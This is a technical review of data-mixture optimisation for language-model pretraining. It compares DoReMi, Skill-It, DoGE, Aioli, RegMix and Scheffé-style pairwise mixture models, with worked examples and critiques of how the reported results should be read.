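Xie and colleagues ran the procedure with 280-million-parameter models on the Pile's 22 sources, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting mixture. The two small runs took 8% as much compute as the large one. Average accuracy on five tests, mostly of factual questions, rose from 20.0% to 26.6%, and the model reached the baseline's final accuracy in 75,000 steps instead of 200,000. The loss fell on all 22 sources, although the procedure had reduced the share of 13 of them. The researchers think this happened because very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, and the model improved on both through transfer from the text in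 between.

The baseline in this comparison was the Pile's hand-set default mixture. Xie and colleagues also compared DoReMi with equal shares, on a Google dataset with eight sources. The first round gave about the same accuracy as equal shares. A second round, which used a new reference model trained with the first round's data weights, matched a mixture that other researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

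The gain on the Pile also depended on the size of the proxy. The 280-million-parameter proxy produced a mixture with 61% Pile-CC, a collection of ordinary web pages, and 10% OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, those shares were 12% and 33%, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture scored 22.4%. Proxies with 70 million and 150 million parameters led to scores of 21.1% and 22.5%. All four mixtures beat the baseline, but the often-quoted gain of 6.5 points came from the 280-million-parameter proxy, and the other three led to gains of between 1 and 2.5 points.

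### Measuring how sources help each other

DoReMi updates the weights using only the model's performance on each source. If training on code also improved the model's mathematics, the rule would not increase code's weight for that reason.

Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*, measured such transfer effects before the main run. In the version of their method, Skill-It, that needs less compute, they train briefly on each source alone and record how far the loss falls on every kind of test text. They put the results in a matrix with one row for each kind of test text and one column for each training source. During the main run, they multiply each entry of this fixed matrix by the current loss on its test text, add up each column, and use the totals in an exponential update like DoReMi's. A source therefore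 gets a larger share of the training data if it helps with text on which the loss is still high.

In one of their experiments, transfer from other tasks helped a model learn to write questions in Spanish. A mixture in which only a quarter of the examples were of that task gave a 4.1% lower loss than the same amount of data devoted entirely to it. The other three quarters were questions in English and answers in both languages.

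The amount of transfer between groups of data depends on how researchers divide the data. When Chen, Roberts and colleagues grouped a legal collection by source, only 3.9% of the possible links between groups showed any benefit. In a set of instructions grouped by type, 97.4% did, so the choice of group hardly mattered.

They also tested the method on pretraining data. They took a model with 3 billion parameters that had already seen a trillion tokens and continued its training on the seven sources of RedPajama. It scored higher after 1 billion tokens of the Skill-It mixture than after 3 billion tokens drawn equally from the sources. However, they computed the mixture once for this experiment and never changed it. The result is therefore evidence that the matrix is useful, but not that adjusting the shares during training helps.

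Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023), in *DoGE*, found a way to estimate a similar matrix without separate runs, by using the model's gradients. The gradient of a loss records, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly, and a training step moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the gradients for code and mathematics point in similar directions, a step that lowers the loss on code will lower the loss on mathematics too. The dot product of the two gradients, written ⟨ , ⟩, measures this agreement. For a small step of size η in which source *j* has weight *w*ⱼ:

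$$\text{fall in } L_i \approx \eta \sum_j w_j \,\langle \nabla L_i, \nabla L_j \rangle$$

Source *j*'s score is the sum of its gradient's dot products with the gradients of every source, including its own. The score then goes into the same kind of exponential update. A source can score highly because training on it helps with other text or because its own gradient is large, which happens when the model still has a lot to learn from it. The method needs one proxy run and no reference model.

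Fan and colleagues learned weights for SlimPajama's seven sources with an 82-million-parameter proxy and used them to train a 684-million-parameter model. Its average perplexity was 15.8, compared with 16.5 for equal weights and 17.2 for DoReMi with proxy training of the same length. They also tried changing the source weights in stages during the larger model's training, following the changes in the proxy's weights, instead of fixing them at the average. Using two or three stages did not clearly improve average perplexity, and using ten made it much worse.

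### The linear law behind all three methods

DoReMi, Skill-It and DoGE look quite different, but Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aioli*, proved that they all adjust the weights as if the same simple law held:

$$L_i^{\text{next}} = L_i^{\text{now}} - \sum_j A_{ij}\, p_j$$

Here *p*ⱼ is source *j*'s share during the next stage of training. The entry *A*ᵢⱼ is how much the loss on text *i* would fall if the whole stage used source *j*, so a positive entry means the source helps. The proof concerns what the methods do, which can differ from what they were designed to do. Xie and colleagues, for instance, designed DoReMi to reduce the worst excess loss, not the average loss.

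What separates the methods is how they fill in the matrix *A*:

| Method | Entry for test text *i* and training source *j* | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| DoReMi | Excess loss if *i* and *j* are the same source, otherwise zero | 2 |
| Skill-It | Current loss on *i*, times the fraction by which training on *j* alone lowers it | One per source |
| DoGE | Dot product of the gradients for *i* and *j* | 1 |
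| Aioli | Measured at intervals during the main run | 0 |

DoReMi's matrix is diagonal, meaning that every entry linking two different sources is zero. It cannot represent transfer.

One update step with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a model trains on equal shares of web pages, books and code, and the true matrix for the next stage is as follows.

| Fall in loss on | If all web | If all books | If all code |
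|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Books | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Code | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| **Total** | **0.20** | **0.16** | **0.17** |

The update multiplies each share by *e* raised to the power of η times the column total, then rescales the shares so that they sum to one. With η = 5, the multipliers are *e*^1.00 = 2.72 for web pages, *e*^0.80 = 2.23 for books and *e*^0.85 = 2.34 for code. Dividing each by their total, 7.28, gives new shares of 37% web pages, 31% books and 32% code. Web pages gain the most because they help with all three kinds of text.

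Suppose the developer sees only the diagonal entries, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.16. The multipliers become 1.65, 1.65 and 2.23, and the new shares are 30% web pages, 30% books and 40% code. Under the true matrix, the sum of the three losses would fall by 0.1760 with these shares, slightly less than the 0.1767 it would fall if the shares were left equal. With the update from the full matrix, it would fall by 0.1781.

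Chen, Hu and colleagues found the same reversal in real training. They trained a model for 2,000 steps on a mixture of GitHub code and C4, a collection of web pages, then tried a range of mixtures for the next 100 steps and fitted a matrix to the changes in loss. The column totals of the full matrix were 0.109 for code and 0.131 for web pages, so web pages should have gained share. A diagonal matrix fitted to the same data had totals of 0.135 and 0.098, so code should have gained share instead.

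The arbitrary constant that made the exponential law's coefficients hard to interpret has no effect here, because adding the same number to every entry in a row raises all the column totals equally, and the rescaling cancels the increase.

If the linear law held exactly, the best choice for the next stage would be to train only on the source with the highest total. The exponential update moves only part of the way towards that mixture. This is sensible because Chen, Hu and colleagues found that the law broke down when a source's share reached zero.

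### The test against equal shares

If the learned weights are sometimes poor, either the law has the wrong form or the methods put the wrong numbers into it. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested both possibilities with 160-million-parameter models and SlimPajama's seven sources. They used six combinations of the sources: three pairs, two groups of three and all seven.

The linear law explained 94.7% of the variation in loss on average (an *R*² of 0.947), and the exponential law of Ye and colleagues, fitted to whole runs, explained 99.1%. There was no clear sign in plots of the errors that the linear law needed extra terms for pairs of sources. The fit was worse when training started from a partly or fully trained model, with the linear law's *R*² falling to about 0.82. It was also poor for one combination outside the six settings, books and C4, where raising the share of books beyond a certain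 point increased the loss on books.

The learned weights did much worse. In each setting, Chen, Hu and colleagues compared each method's average test perplexity over the sources with that of equal shares. Equal shares scored between 16.5 and 47.2, depending on the setting. In the table, a negative number means the method did better than equal shares.

| Method | Extra runs | Settings where it beat equal shares | Best result | Worst result | All seven sources |
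|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trying mixtures and keeping the best | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.65 | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Exponential law | 10 | 4 of 6 | −0.64 | +1.64 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | One per source | 5 of 6 | −0.73 | +0.55 | −0.18 |
| DoReMi | 2 | 3 of 6 | −0.39 | +6.90 | +0.70 |
| DoGE | 1 | 1 of 6 | −0.68 | +1.84 | +0.95 |
| Aioli | 0 | 6 of 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

None of the earlier methods beat equal shares in every setting, even though equal shares require no extra training. DoReMi's two large failures, of 5.3 and 6.9 points, both came in settings that combined code with web pages.

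To test whether the matrices caused the poor results, the researchers estimated the true matrix at one point in training for the pairs and groups of three. Methods whose column totals were closer to the true ones tended to improve more on equal shares, though this accounted for only about half of the variation (*R*² = 0.49).

Their own method, Aioli, keeps the linear law and the exponential update but measures the matrix directly. At the start of each stage, the model trains in short bursts, alternating between mixtures that each consist mostly of one source. The researchers record how every loss changes after each burst, solve linear equations for the matrix entries, update the shares, and train on the new mixture for the rest of the stage. The bursts are part of the main run, so the only extra computation is measuring the losses more often.

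Aioli was the only method to beat equal shares in all six settings, but its gains were small. It lowered perplexity by 0.27 points on average, and by roughly 1% or less in every setting. Aioli helped more when it was used during the full run to adjust shares that other methods had to learn from shortened runs. This improved those methods' results in 28 of 30 cases, by 1.2 points on average and about 12 at most.

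The test was small, which limits how much it counts against the older methods. I calculate from the batch size and number of steps that the runs on two or three sources used about 80 million tokens and those on all seven used about 660 million, far less than the 3 billion used in each of Olmix's proxy runs. No method could use more than ten extra runs, and Chen, Hu and colleagues expect the exponential law to do better on many sources when more runs are allowed. The score also counted every source equally, which favours equal shares, so a developer who cares mostly about code and mathematics would have less reason to treat equal shares as a strong baseline.

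Another of their experiments suggests that larger gains were possible. All the methods that adjust shares during training are greedy, meaning that they choose what looks best for the next stage without planning ahead. For three pairs of sources, the researchers divided training into two stages and tried 81 combinations of mixtures. The greedy choice was best for two of the pairs. For the third pair, GitHub code and C4, the greedy schedule used 60% code in the first stage and 40% in the second, and reached a perplexity of 36.5. The best schedule used 30% and then 60%, and reached 34.7. That gap is about five times Aioli's improvement over equal shares for the same pair.

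Fan and colleagues found that DoGE beat equal shares on SlimPajama's seven sources by 0.7 points, but Chen, Hu and colleagues found that it lost by 0.9. The later test used smaller final models and a quarter as many tokens per step, which would make the gradients noisier, but nobody has shown that this explains the conflicting results.

*DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which implements several methods in one piece of software, reports more favourable results for DoReMi. Compared with SlimPajama's default proportions, DoReMi and another method that adjusts shares during training both improved perplexity and scores on the MMLU exam for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, at 6 billion and at 30 billion tokens. But those default proportions did worse than equal shares on MMLU in the experiments of Shukor and colleagues, so DoReMi can improve on them and still do worse than equal shares.

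### Weights that do not settle

A method that learns weights in a single run is useful only if another run would give similar weights. Fan and colleagues found that DoReMi's weights swung widely from step to step. Even the averaged weights, which should be steadier, changed by 0.08 per source when they lengthened DoReMi's training from 10,000 to 50,000 steps. That is more than half the average share, which is 0.14 with seven sources. Xie and colleagues had reported that the weights became stable after about 50,000 steps, but they had plotted smoothed weights. DoGE's averaged weights were steadier, changing by less than 0.015 per source when Fan and colleagues used a smaller or larger proxy model.

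*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (Yuan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) attributes the swings in the weights to a language model usually seeing each text only once. Every batch contains new text, so the loss on a source fluctuates from batch to batch, and the weights fluctuate with it.

To fix this, they learn a probability distribution over mixtures instead of a single list of weights. A small neural network takes the current loss on each source as input and sets the distribution, from which they draw each source's share of the next batch. They then adjust the network to favour mixtures that lower the loss on held-out text, with a penalty for moving too far from a uniform distribution. The recommended mixture is the average of the final distribution. In their plots, the weights changed smoothly and soon settled. When they removed the distribution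 and learned the weights directly, the weights fluctuated and Pile-CC received nearly all the weight.

The held-out text also came from Pile-CC, so a mixture that was almost all Pile-CC may have been close to optimal for the method's objective. Part of the benefit may therefore come from the penalty, which keeps the mixture broad, rather than from better handling of noisy losses.

Yuan and colleagues trained a proxy model with only 1 million parameters on 0.4 billion tokens, which took about 1% of the compute that DoReMi needed. They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens and tested them on 13 benchmarks. Their mixture scored 48.5% on average, compared with 48.2% for RegMix, 47.9% for DoReMi and 45.8% for shares chosen by hand. They did not test equal shares.

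*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) keeps the sampling shares fixed and changes how much each source's loss counts in training. Each source's weight is inversely proportional to the square root of its recent average loss, so the weight can change only as quickly as that average does. In a run of 30 billion tokens with seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, the ratio between the two weights stayed steady after the warm-up period. The rule makes this stability almost certain, whether or not the ratio is a good one. Like DoReMi, the rule also does not account for transfer between sources, because the ratio between two sources' weights depends only on those sources' own losses.

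### One mixture, not a map

If a developer runs DoReMi and learns that Pile-CC should make up 61% of the mixture, the developer still does not know how much worse 40% would be. Judging by four of the mixtures that Yuan and colleagues tested, it may be hardly any worse.

| Mixture | Pile-CC | Wikipedia | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 59% | 31% | 48.5% |
| RegMix | 87% | 2% | 48.2% |
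| DoReMi | 61% | 7% | 47.9% |
| Pile-CC alone | 100% | 0% | 47.8% |

The shares differ greatly, but the scores are all within a point of each other. Someone who saw only one of these lists of weights might conclude that Wikipedia was essential or nearly worthless, depending on the list.

A weight also does not measure how valuable a source is. DoReMi cut the share of arXiv scientific papers in the Pile from 10.5% to 0.4%. A cut like this can mean that the proxy learned the source quickly, that neither model could predict it well, or that the reference model had not learned much from it either. A model trained without the source could still be worse.

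The matrices behind the weights contain more information because they estimate how each source affects each kind of text, but each matrix applies to only one moment in training. Chen, Hu and colleagues measured the matrix twice in one run on equal shares of GitHub code and C4. The column totals favoured code after 2,000 steps and web pages, very slightly, after 4,000. A developer could not tell from either matrix what would happen if they changed the share of code for the whole run.

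This matters when circumstances change. If a developer loses the licence for a large collection of books, they can use a fitted mixing law to look for the best mixture without those books. If they have only a list of learned weights, they must either scale up the remaining shares without knowing whether the new mixture is a good one, or run the method again.

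## The view that sources must be studied in combination

Neither the exponential law nor the linear law behind DoReMi, Skill-It and DoGE has a coefficient for any particular pair of sources. A developer therefore could not tell from either law's coefficients whether, for example, code helps a model mainly when there is plenty of ordinary prose beside it. Researchers who think such combinations matter measure them directly with Henry Scheffé's 1958 formula, described earlier, which gives every pair its own coefficient.

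### A coefficient for every pair

Scheffé's first-order model predicts an outcome *y* from the shares alone:

$$y = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$$

Each βᵢ is the predicted outcome for a mixture made up entirely of component *i*. Because the shares add up to one, raising every βᵢ by 2 raises every prediction by 2, so the formula needs no separate constant. The coefficients therefore don't contain the arbitrary constant that made the exponential law hard to interpret.

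The second-order model adds a term βᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ for each pair of components. In a half-and-half blend, *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ is ¼, so βᵢⱼ is four times the amount by which that blend differs from the average of its two components. Squared terms would be redundant because the existing terms already cover them. In a blend of two components, for example, *x*₁² equals *x*₁ − *x*₁*x*₂.

*Simplex-lattice designs*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, describes an experiment in which three plastics were spun into yarn. Experimenters measured how far the yarn stretched when it contained one plastic or equal parts of two. The averages for single plastics were 11.7 for polyethylene, 9.4 for polystyrene and 16.4 for polypropylene.

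| Half-and-half blend | Average of the two plastics alone | Measured | Pair coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyethylene and polystyrene | 10.55 | 15.3 | +19.0 |
| Polyethylene and polypropylene | 14.05 | 16.9 | +11.4 |
| Polystyrene and polypropylene | 12.90 | 10.5 | −9.6 |

Polystyrene stretched least on its own. Replacing half of the polyethylene with polystyrene increased the stretch from 11.7 to 15.3, but replacing half of the polypropylene with it reduced the stretch from 16.4 to 10.5. No single number could describe how useful polystyrene is, because its effect depended on which plastic it was mixed with.

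Adding a component can hurt even when its pair coefficient is favourable, because the component may be much worse on its own. Adding a little polyethylene to pure polypropylene changes the result at a rate of 11.7 − 16.4 + 11.4 = +6.7 per unit of share, so the first percentage point adds about 0.07. If the pair coefficient had been +3 instead of +11.4, the rate would have been −1.7. Pure polypropylene would then have been the best choice, even though a blend would still have done better than the weighted average of the two plastics.

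### The data from RegMix

Fitting such a model to pretraining data requires many runs on varied mixtures. *RegMix* trained 512 small models on a billion tokens each, every one on a different random mixture of 17 of the Pile's 22 sources. It left out the other five because of copyright concerns. It drew the mixtures around the natural proportions but varied the spread, so that some mixtures were broad and others had most of their text from a few sources.

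RegMix describes these models as having 1 million parameters. Chen, Murray and colleagues examined the public code and found that the true size was closer to 15 million. The difference is probably the embedding table, which RegMix leaves out of its count. The table holds 256 numbers for each of 50,432 tokens, or about 13 million.

They predicted the loss on Pile-CC, the collection of ordinary web pages, because across 64 models with 1 billion parameters it tracked most benchmark scores more closely than the loss on any other source, including Wikipedia. They fitted both a weighted sum of the shares and a LightGBM model, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts mixtures by whether certain shares are above or below certain values. LightGBM can capture the effects of combinations, but it does not produce a coefficient for any pair of sources.

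Both methods ranked new mixtures well. For the 64 larger models, the rank correlation between predictions and results was 0.880 with the weighted sum and 0.971 with LightGBM. The gap suggests that the effects of the sources are not simply additive.

The researchers then used LightGBM to predict the loss for a large number of simulated mixtures and averaged the 100 with the lowest predicted loss. This produced the mixture mentioned earlier, with 87% Pile-CC; the next largest source, at 6%, was chat logs from Ubuntu users. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on this mixture averaged 47.3% over 14 benchmarks, compared with 45.1% for the Pile's hand-set proportions and 46.8% for Pile-CC alone. In a second evaluation, which repeated each test five times, the mixture scored 41.5% and Pile-CC alone scored 41.2%, a difference about the size of the variation between repeats. Mixing other sources into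 the web pages made little difference on these benchmarks.

### What the pairs look like

Mao and Du fitted Scheffé's models to RegMix's 512 runs. With 17 sources, the second-order model has 17 coefficients for single sources and 136 for pairs. Adding so many terms to a formula always makes it fit better, even if they describe only noise, so they used an *F*-test to check whether the improvement was larger than chance would produce:

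$$F = \frac{(\text{RSS}_1 - \text{RSS}_2)/136}{\text{RSS}_2/359}$$

RSS₁ and RSS₂ are the sums of squared errors of the first-order and second-order models, and 359 is the number of runs minus the number of coefficients. *F* would be close to 1 if the pairs had no real effect, but it was 6.51. The pair terms removed about 71% of the squared error left by the first-order model, whereas 136 useless terms would have removed about 27%. The additive formula is therefore clearly wrong for these data. Chen, Hu and colleagues saw no clear need for pair terms in their linear law, but that law predicts the change in loss over one stage of training, whereas RegMix's data are losses at the end of whole runs.

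The test shows that the pair terms improve the fit as a group, but not which pairs matter. To find out, Mao and Du refitted the model with a penalty on coefficient size, which shrinks weak coefficients to zero. The refitted model kept all 17 single-source terms and 63 of the 136 pair terms. Of those pair terms, 51 had negative coefficients, which lower the predicted loss, and 12 had positive ones.

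| Pair | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Pile-CC and arXiv papers | −2.62 |
| Pile-CC and PubMed Central (medical papers) | −2.36 |
| Pile-CC and FreeLaw (court opinions) | −2.31 |
| Pile-CC and GitHub code | −2.24 |
| Mathematics problems and PubMed abstracts | +1.62 |
| NIH grant records and GitHub code | +1.45 |
| Mathematics problems and PubMed Central | +1.11 |

The four strongest pairs all include Pile-CC, as do the next three negative ones. Mao and Du conclude that much of web text's value comes from how well it complements other sources. In the fitted model, papers, court opinions and code look poor on their own but more useful alongside web pages. However, the measured outcome was the loss on Pile-CC itself, and diminishing returns from Pile-CC's own share could produce the same pattern even if the sources don't complement each other.

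A coefficient's effect is easy to misjudge because the coefficient is multiplied by both sources' shares. In an equal blend of Pile-CC and arXiv papers, the interaction lowers the predicted loss by 0.66 compared with the average of the two sources alone. In the Pile's hand-set proportions, adjusted to the 17 sources, the shares are 14.2% and 13.4%, so the same coefficient lowers the predicted loss by only 0.05.

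Despite these negative coefficients, adding papers or code to web pages helps only if the gain from the pair outweighs the gap between the two sources on their own, as with the plastics. RegMix's recommended mixture is some evidence that the gain is too small, since the four sources that form the strongest pairs with Pile-CC together make up only 0.5% of the mixture. These sources complement Pile-CC in Mao and Du's model, but LightGBM still predicted that more web pages would give better results on web pages.

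The single-source coefficients need even more caution. The Enron emails, a collection of messages from one company, have the lowest coefficient, while Pile-CC, a collection of web pages, has only the sixth lowest. Mao and Du warn against taking this to mean that a model trained only on Enron emails would predict web pages better than one trained only on web pages. RegMix's random mixtures tended to contain almost no Enron emails, so the formula has to extrapolate a long way to reach a mixture made entirely of them. In 16 of the mixtures that RegMix lists for its larger models, Enron's share was always below 0.1%.

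### Whether pair terms improve the ranking

The formula could still help choose mixtures even if its coefficients are hard to interpret. Mao and Du tested this by fitting the additive model, the pairwise model and LightGBM to the 512 small runs, then using each to rank mixtures not used in the fit. They had 256 of these for the two smaller model sizes but only 64 for the largest.

| Formula | Rank correlation, 1M | 60M | 1B | 95% interval at 1B | Pairs of mixtures in the right order at 1B |
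|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.902 | 0.892 | 0.879 | 0.767 to 0.942 | 86.4% |
| Pairwise | 0.937 | 0.939 | 0.975 | 0.949 to 0.985 | 93.7% |
| LightGBM | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.962 | 0.913 to 0.982 | 92.7% |

The pairwise model was better than the additive one at every size. The 64 mixtures allow 2,016 two-way comparisons. At the largest size, the additive model got about 274 of these wrong and the pairwise model about 127. A developer using only the additive model would still avoid most bad mixtures, but adding the pair terms roughly halved the mistakes.

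The pairwise model's narrow lead over LightGBM at 1 billion parameters means little. The intervals overlap, and RegMix's own LightGBM fit scored 0.971 at that size, almost the same as the pairwise model's 0.975. The intervals are probably also too narrow, because Mao and Du resampled the 64 mixtures but kept the fitted formulas fixed, which leaves out the uncertainty from the 512 small runs.

LightGBM's lead is much clearer at the smaller sizes. At 1 million parameters, its interval runs from 0.986 to 0.992, well above the pairwise model's 0.914 to 0.952. So the loss depends on the mixture in ways that pair terms cannot capture, such as effects that involve three sources or that appear only once a share passes a threshold. The pairwise model's advantage is that a person can inspect its coefficients.

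### Choosing which mixtures to train on

Mao and Du also argue that researchers should choose the mixtures for their small runs deliberately instead of drawing them at random. Suppose there are only two sources, A and B, and a researcher can afford three runs. If A's share is 0%, 50% and 100%, the pair coefficient is:

$$\beta_{AB} = 4y_{50} - 2y_0 - 2y_{100}$$

If each measured loss has a random error of about 0.01, the estimated coefficient has an error of about 0.05. If the researcher instead uses shares of 40%, 50% and 60%, the curve bends so little that the random errors almost hide the bend. The error in the coefficient then rises to about 1.2, roughly 25 times as large, for the same number of runs.

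*I-optimal design* extends this reasoning to any number of sources. It looks for the set of runs that makes the formula's predictions least uncertain on average over all possible mixtures. The quantity to minimise is:

$$\operatorname{tr}\big[(Z^{\top}Z)^{-1}W\big]$$

Each row of the matrix *Z* lists one run's shares and their pairwise products. The matrix *W* represents the mixtures for which the researcher wants predictions. The inverse of *Z*ᵀ*Z* shows how uncertain the coefficients will be, and *W* weights those uncertainties by how much they matter for the predictions. The criterion does not depend on the losses, so a researcher can compute it before training any models. Mao and Du did not want to assume that pairs matter, so they minimised the average of the criterion's logarithm for the additive and pairwise models.

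For 17 sources, the best designs put nearly every share at 0, 0.5 or 1. A run on a single source measures that source's coefficient directly, and a half-and-half run measures how far the result for a pair departs from the average of the two sources' separate results. Random designs of 512 runs had an average prediction variance about 13 times as high as that of the best designs.

Mao and Du used a simulation to test whether better designs would need fewer runs. They treated the pairwise model fitted to RegMix's data as the truth and used it to generate losses for the new designs, with random noise added. They then refitted the model to these losses and used it to rank the 64 mixtures for the largest models. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of 12 design sizes and found that the model ranked the mixtures as well with roughly 350 well-chosen runs as with RegMix's original 512. They describe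 the saving as about a quarter, though 350 runs would be closer to a third fewer.

The simulation assumes that the fitted surface is the true one. A design that trains only on single sources and half-and-half pairs is ideal if the loss follows a pairwise formula. If it does not, the design has almost no runs in the region where the formula would be inaccurate. Mao and Du repeated the simulation with an additive surface and again found an advantage, but an additive surface is simpler than a pairwise one. LightGBM's better predictions at the smaller sizes suggest that the true surface is more complicated than either.

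Developers also want predictions for mixtures of many sources rather than one or two. NIST's handbook advises experimenters with this aim to add runs in the interior of the design, where the mixture contains every source. Some of the ideal runs are impractical. The Enron emails contain at most about half a billion tokens, so a billion-token run on them alone would go through them at least twice, and the loss would reflect the repetition as well as the source.

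The number of pairs becomes a problem as developers divide their data more finely. With the 64 sources in Olmix's largest experiment, the pairwise model would have 2,080 coefficients. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that about three runs per source are enough, but this finding applies only to a formula without pair terms.

### Bonus tokens in public models

Researchers can look for interactions between sources without training new models, because developers have already released many that were trained on different mixtures. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, collected 52 such models, ranging from 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted the training data into eight sources (books, code, encyclopedias, legal text, mathematics, questions and answers, science and web pages) and tested the models on 11 benchmarks.

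Their first-order law starts from the standard scaling law and lets the mixture change how quickly more data lowers the loss. For each benchmark:

$$L = L_\infty + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \prod_k (p_k D)^{-\gamma_k p_k}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *p*ₖ the share of source *k*. A positive γₖ means that text from source *k* lowers the loss on this benchmark faster than average text does, and a negative γₖ means that it does so more slowly. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the coefficients were +1.34 for mathematics, +0.47 for code and −0.90 for books.

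The second-order law adds interactions between sources in the form of "bonus tokens". If two sources work well together, the model behaves as though it had trained on more text than it really had. In the term *B*/*D*^β, an effective number of tokens replaces *D*:

$$\ln D_{\text{eff}} = \ln D + \sum_{k<l} (\gamma_k + \gamma_l)\,\sigma_{kl}\, s_{kl}$$

Here *s*ₖₗ is almost exactly the logarithm of the number of tokens from the scarcer of the two sources, and zero if either source is absent. The coefficient σₖₗ measures how well the pair works together and is the same for every benchmark. The γ coefficients adjust the effect for each benchmark.

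Suppose γₖ + γₗ is 0.02 for some benchmark, σₖₗ is 2.4, and the scarcer source supplies 10 billion tokens. The natural logarithm of 10 billion is about 23, so the product is 0.02 × 2.4 × 23 = 1.1. Since *e*^1.1 is about 3, the model should do as well as if it had trained on three times as many tokens.

With only 1 million tokens from the scarcer source, a ten-thousandth as much, the logarithm is still 13.8, and the effective number of tokens still almost doubles. The term therefore depends mostly on whether both sources are present and very little on how much of each there is. Even if the estimates are right, they are little help to a developer deciding whether to use 5% or 20% code. A pair of sources with a positive σ can also reduce the effective number of tokens for a benchmark, which happens when γₖ + γₗ is negative for that benchmark.

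The three largest estimates were +2.55 for code with science, +2.40 for code with mathematics, and +2.39 for questions and answers with web pages, the last with a 90% interval from 0.54 to 4.23. The clearest negative estimate was for mathematics with books. Hamidieh and colleagues also refitted the law to 30 of the models from a single project. The project's developers had trained some of these without code, or without both mathematics and code. The estimate for questions and answers with web pages was again clearly positive, at +2.52.

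The pair terms hardly helped to predict the results of models that were not used in the fit, which makes these estimates less convincing.

| Law | Median *R*² over benchmarks | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.874 |
| Second-order, with pair terms | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.866 |
| Exponential law of Ye and colleagues, with model size and tokens added | 0.910 | 0.871 | 0.554 |

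The pair terms raised the median slightly but lowered the mean and the worst result. The exponential law has no coefficients for pairs, yet its median was almost as high as the second-order law's. Accounting for the mixture at all mattered much more on some benchmarks. On HumanEval, a scaling law that included only model size and total tokens had an *R*² of 0.41, while the first-order law reached 0.92.

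So the public models provide good evidence that the mixture matters, but much weaker evidence that particular pairs of sources do. The 52 mixtures also vary mainly in two directions, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the 28 possible pairs.

### The follow-up training runs

Hamidieh and colleagues also trained new models to test their estimates, but they used only the first-order coefficients to choose the mixtures. For each of three benchmarks, they built one mixture that the law predicted would do well and one it predicted would do badly. Each mixture was 50% one source, 40% another and 2% each of the remaining five (they had no legal text for these runs). They compared both with a mixture of all seven sources in equal shares.

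For HumanEval, the predicted best mixture was mostly mathematics and code, and the predicted worst was mostly books and encyclopedias. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best was mathematics and encyclopedias, and the worst was books and web pages. For IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the best was code and mathematics, and the worst was books and science. The scores are in bits per byte, so lower is better.

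| Benchmark and model size | Predicted best | Balanced | Predicted worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, 30M parameters | 1.110 | 1.268 | 1.503 |
| HumanEval, 150M | 0.721 | 0.868 | 1.058 |
| GSM8K, 30M | 1.779 | 1.818 | 1.935 |
| GSM8K, 150M | 1.402 | 1.643 | 1.591 |
| IFEval, 30M | 1.513 | 1.451 | 1.551 |
| IFEval, 150M | 1.324 | 1.366 | 1.365 |

The predicted best mixture beat the predicted worst in all six comparisons, a success for coefficients estimated entirely from other people's models. HumanEval was not a demanding test, though, because few developers would expect a model trained mostly on books and encyclopedias to write better programs than one trained mostly on mathematics and code.

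The law did less well on a harder test, comparison with the balanced mixture. On IFEval, the smaller model trained on the mixture predicted to be best scored 1.513, worse than the 1.451 of the one trained on the balanced mixture (lower is better). On GSM8K, the larger model trained on the mixture predicted to be worst did better than the one trained on the balanced mixture, even though mathematics made up 2% of its training text, compared with 14% of the balanced mixture.

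None of these runs tested whether sources interact. The mixture for HumanEval combined mathematics with code, the pair that ranks so high under the second-order law, but it would have been a good mixture for programming even if the two effects only added up. To test the pair, researchers would need to compare a model trained mostly on mathematics, one trained mostly on code and one trained on an even blend of the two, keeping the shares of the other sources the same in all three. If mathematics and code work better together, the blend should beat the average of the other two models by more than diminishing returns from each source alone would explain.

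## Whether interactions between sources can be identified

Mao and Du found a coefficient of −2.62 for Pile-CC web pages combined with arXiv papers. This number depends partly on the scale used to measure performance, how quickly extra web pages lose their value, and which mixtures the researchers tried. It therefore doesn't show on its own that each kind of text teaches a model something the other lacks.

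### The choice of scale

Suppose there are two sources and the loss on some test text follows the exponential law, with no term for the pair:

$$L = 2 + e^{-2x_2}$$

A model trained only on the first source has a loss of 3, and one trained only on the second has a loss of 2.135. If the effects added up, a model trained on equal parts of both would have a loss of 2.568, but the law gives 2.368, which is 0.20 lower. The pair coefficient in Scheffé's model is four times this difference, or about −0.80, so a researcher who fitted Scheffé's model would report that the two sources work well together.

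If the researcher subtracts 2 from each loss and takes logarithms, the two sources have values of 0 and −2 and the blend has a value of −1, exactly halfway between them, so the interaction disappears. Both scales are valid, and the choice between them is partly a matter of convenience.

The papers do not give a general formula for this effect, but one is easy to derive. Let *u* and *v* be the reducible losses of the two sources on their own, meaning the loss minus the constant *c*. Under the exponential law, the reducible loss of the half-and-half mixture is √(*uv*), so the pair coefficient is:

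$$\beta = 4\left(\sqrt{uv} - \frac{u+v}{2}\right) = -2\left(\sqrt{u} - \sqrt{v}\right)^2$$

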